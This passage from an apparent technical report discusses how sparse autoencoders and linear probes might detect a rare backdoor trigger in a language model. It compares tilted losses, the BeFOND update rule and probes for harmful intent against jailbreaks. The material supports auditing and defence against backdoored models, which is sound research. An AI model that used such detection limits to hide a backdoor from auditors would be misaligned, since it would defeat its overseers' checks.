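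The effect of tilting also depends on the size of the training batch. With one example per batch, the logarithm cancels the exponential and the tilted loss equals the ordinary loss. Yıldırım and colleagues avoid this by dropping the logarithm, but the weights can then become so large that training needs a lower learning rate. Muhamed and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens. Only about one batch in 250 would contain the trigger, and in the others the tilt would direct training towards something else.

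### Changing how fast rare features are learned

A third approach keeps both the text and the average but changes how training responds to rare features. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) point out that the average gradient for a latent's direction is proportional to the feature's frequency. Plain gradient descent would therefore take about 100,000 times as long to correct the trigger's direction as to correct the direction of a feature present on 10% of tokens. They show under simplifying assumptions that Adam, the optimiser most SAEs are trained with, reduces such ratios to roughly their square root, which would still leave a factor of about 300.

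The BeFOND method rescales the updates to cancel the effect of how often each feature occurs. Under idealised conditions, it provably learns common and rare features at the same rate. It also replaces the encoder with a series of steps in which overlapping latents compete to explain the activation.

On the artificial benchmark from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, with one latent available for every feature, BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of features better than every other design tested. On Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND with 524,288 latents, trained on 50 million tokens, reached a single-latent probing accuracy of 0.789, compared with 0.774 for a Gemma Scope SAE trained on 8 billion tokens. BeFOND's repeated steps require more compute per token, which offsets some of the saving from training on fewer tokens.

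Even with faster learning, BeFOND still minimises an average, so a dictionary with fewer latents than features can still drop a rare feature in favour of a common one. The proof also holds only for latents that are active in the current batch, and no update rule can learn the trigger from a batch that doesn't contain it. Even the rarest features in the benchmark are far more common than the trigger, so the results don't show how well the method would work at the trigger's frequency.

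### When a probe is enough

Someone who has labelled examples of the concept can train a linear probe instead of a dictionary. An SAE with $M$ latents has about $2M$ times as many weights as a probe on the same activations, or about 33,000 times as many for the smaller dictionaries in this section. Muhamed and colleagues' experiments took up to 12 hours on four GPUs, even though they started from an SAE that someone else had already trained.

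The probe will usually also be more accurate. DeepMind's probes for harmful intent did better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than probes on SAE latents, even after the team finetuned the SAE on chat data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations show that a question is answerable. Probes on the residual stream outperformed SAE features, at least within a single domain.

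Specialised dictionaries make more sense when an auditor has text from a suspicious domain but doesn't know which concepts in it to label. Five biographies or a few pages of physics are enough to start the search, and the resulting latents may suggest hypotheses to test.
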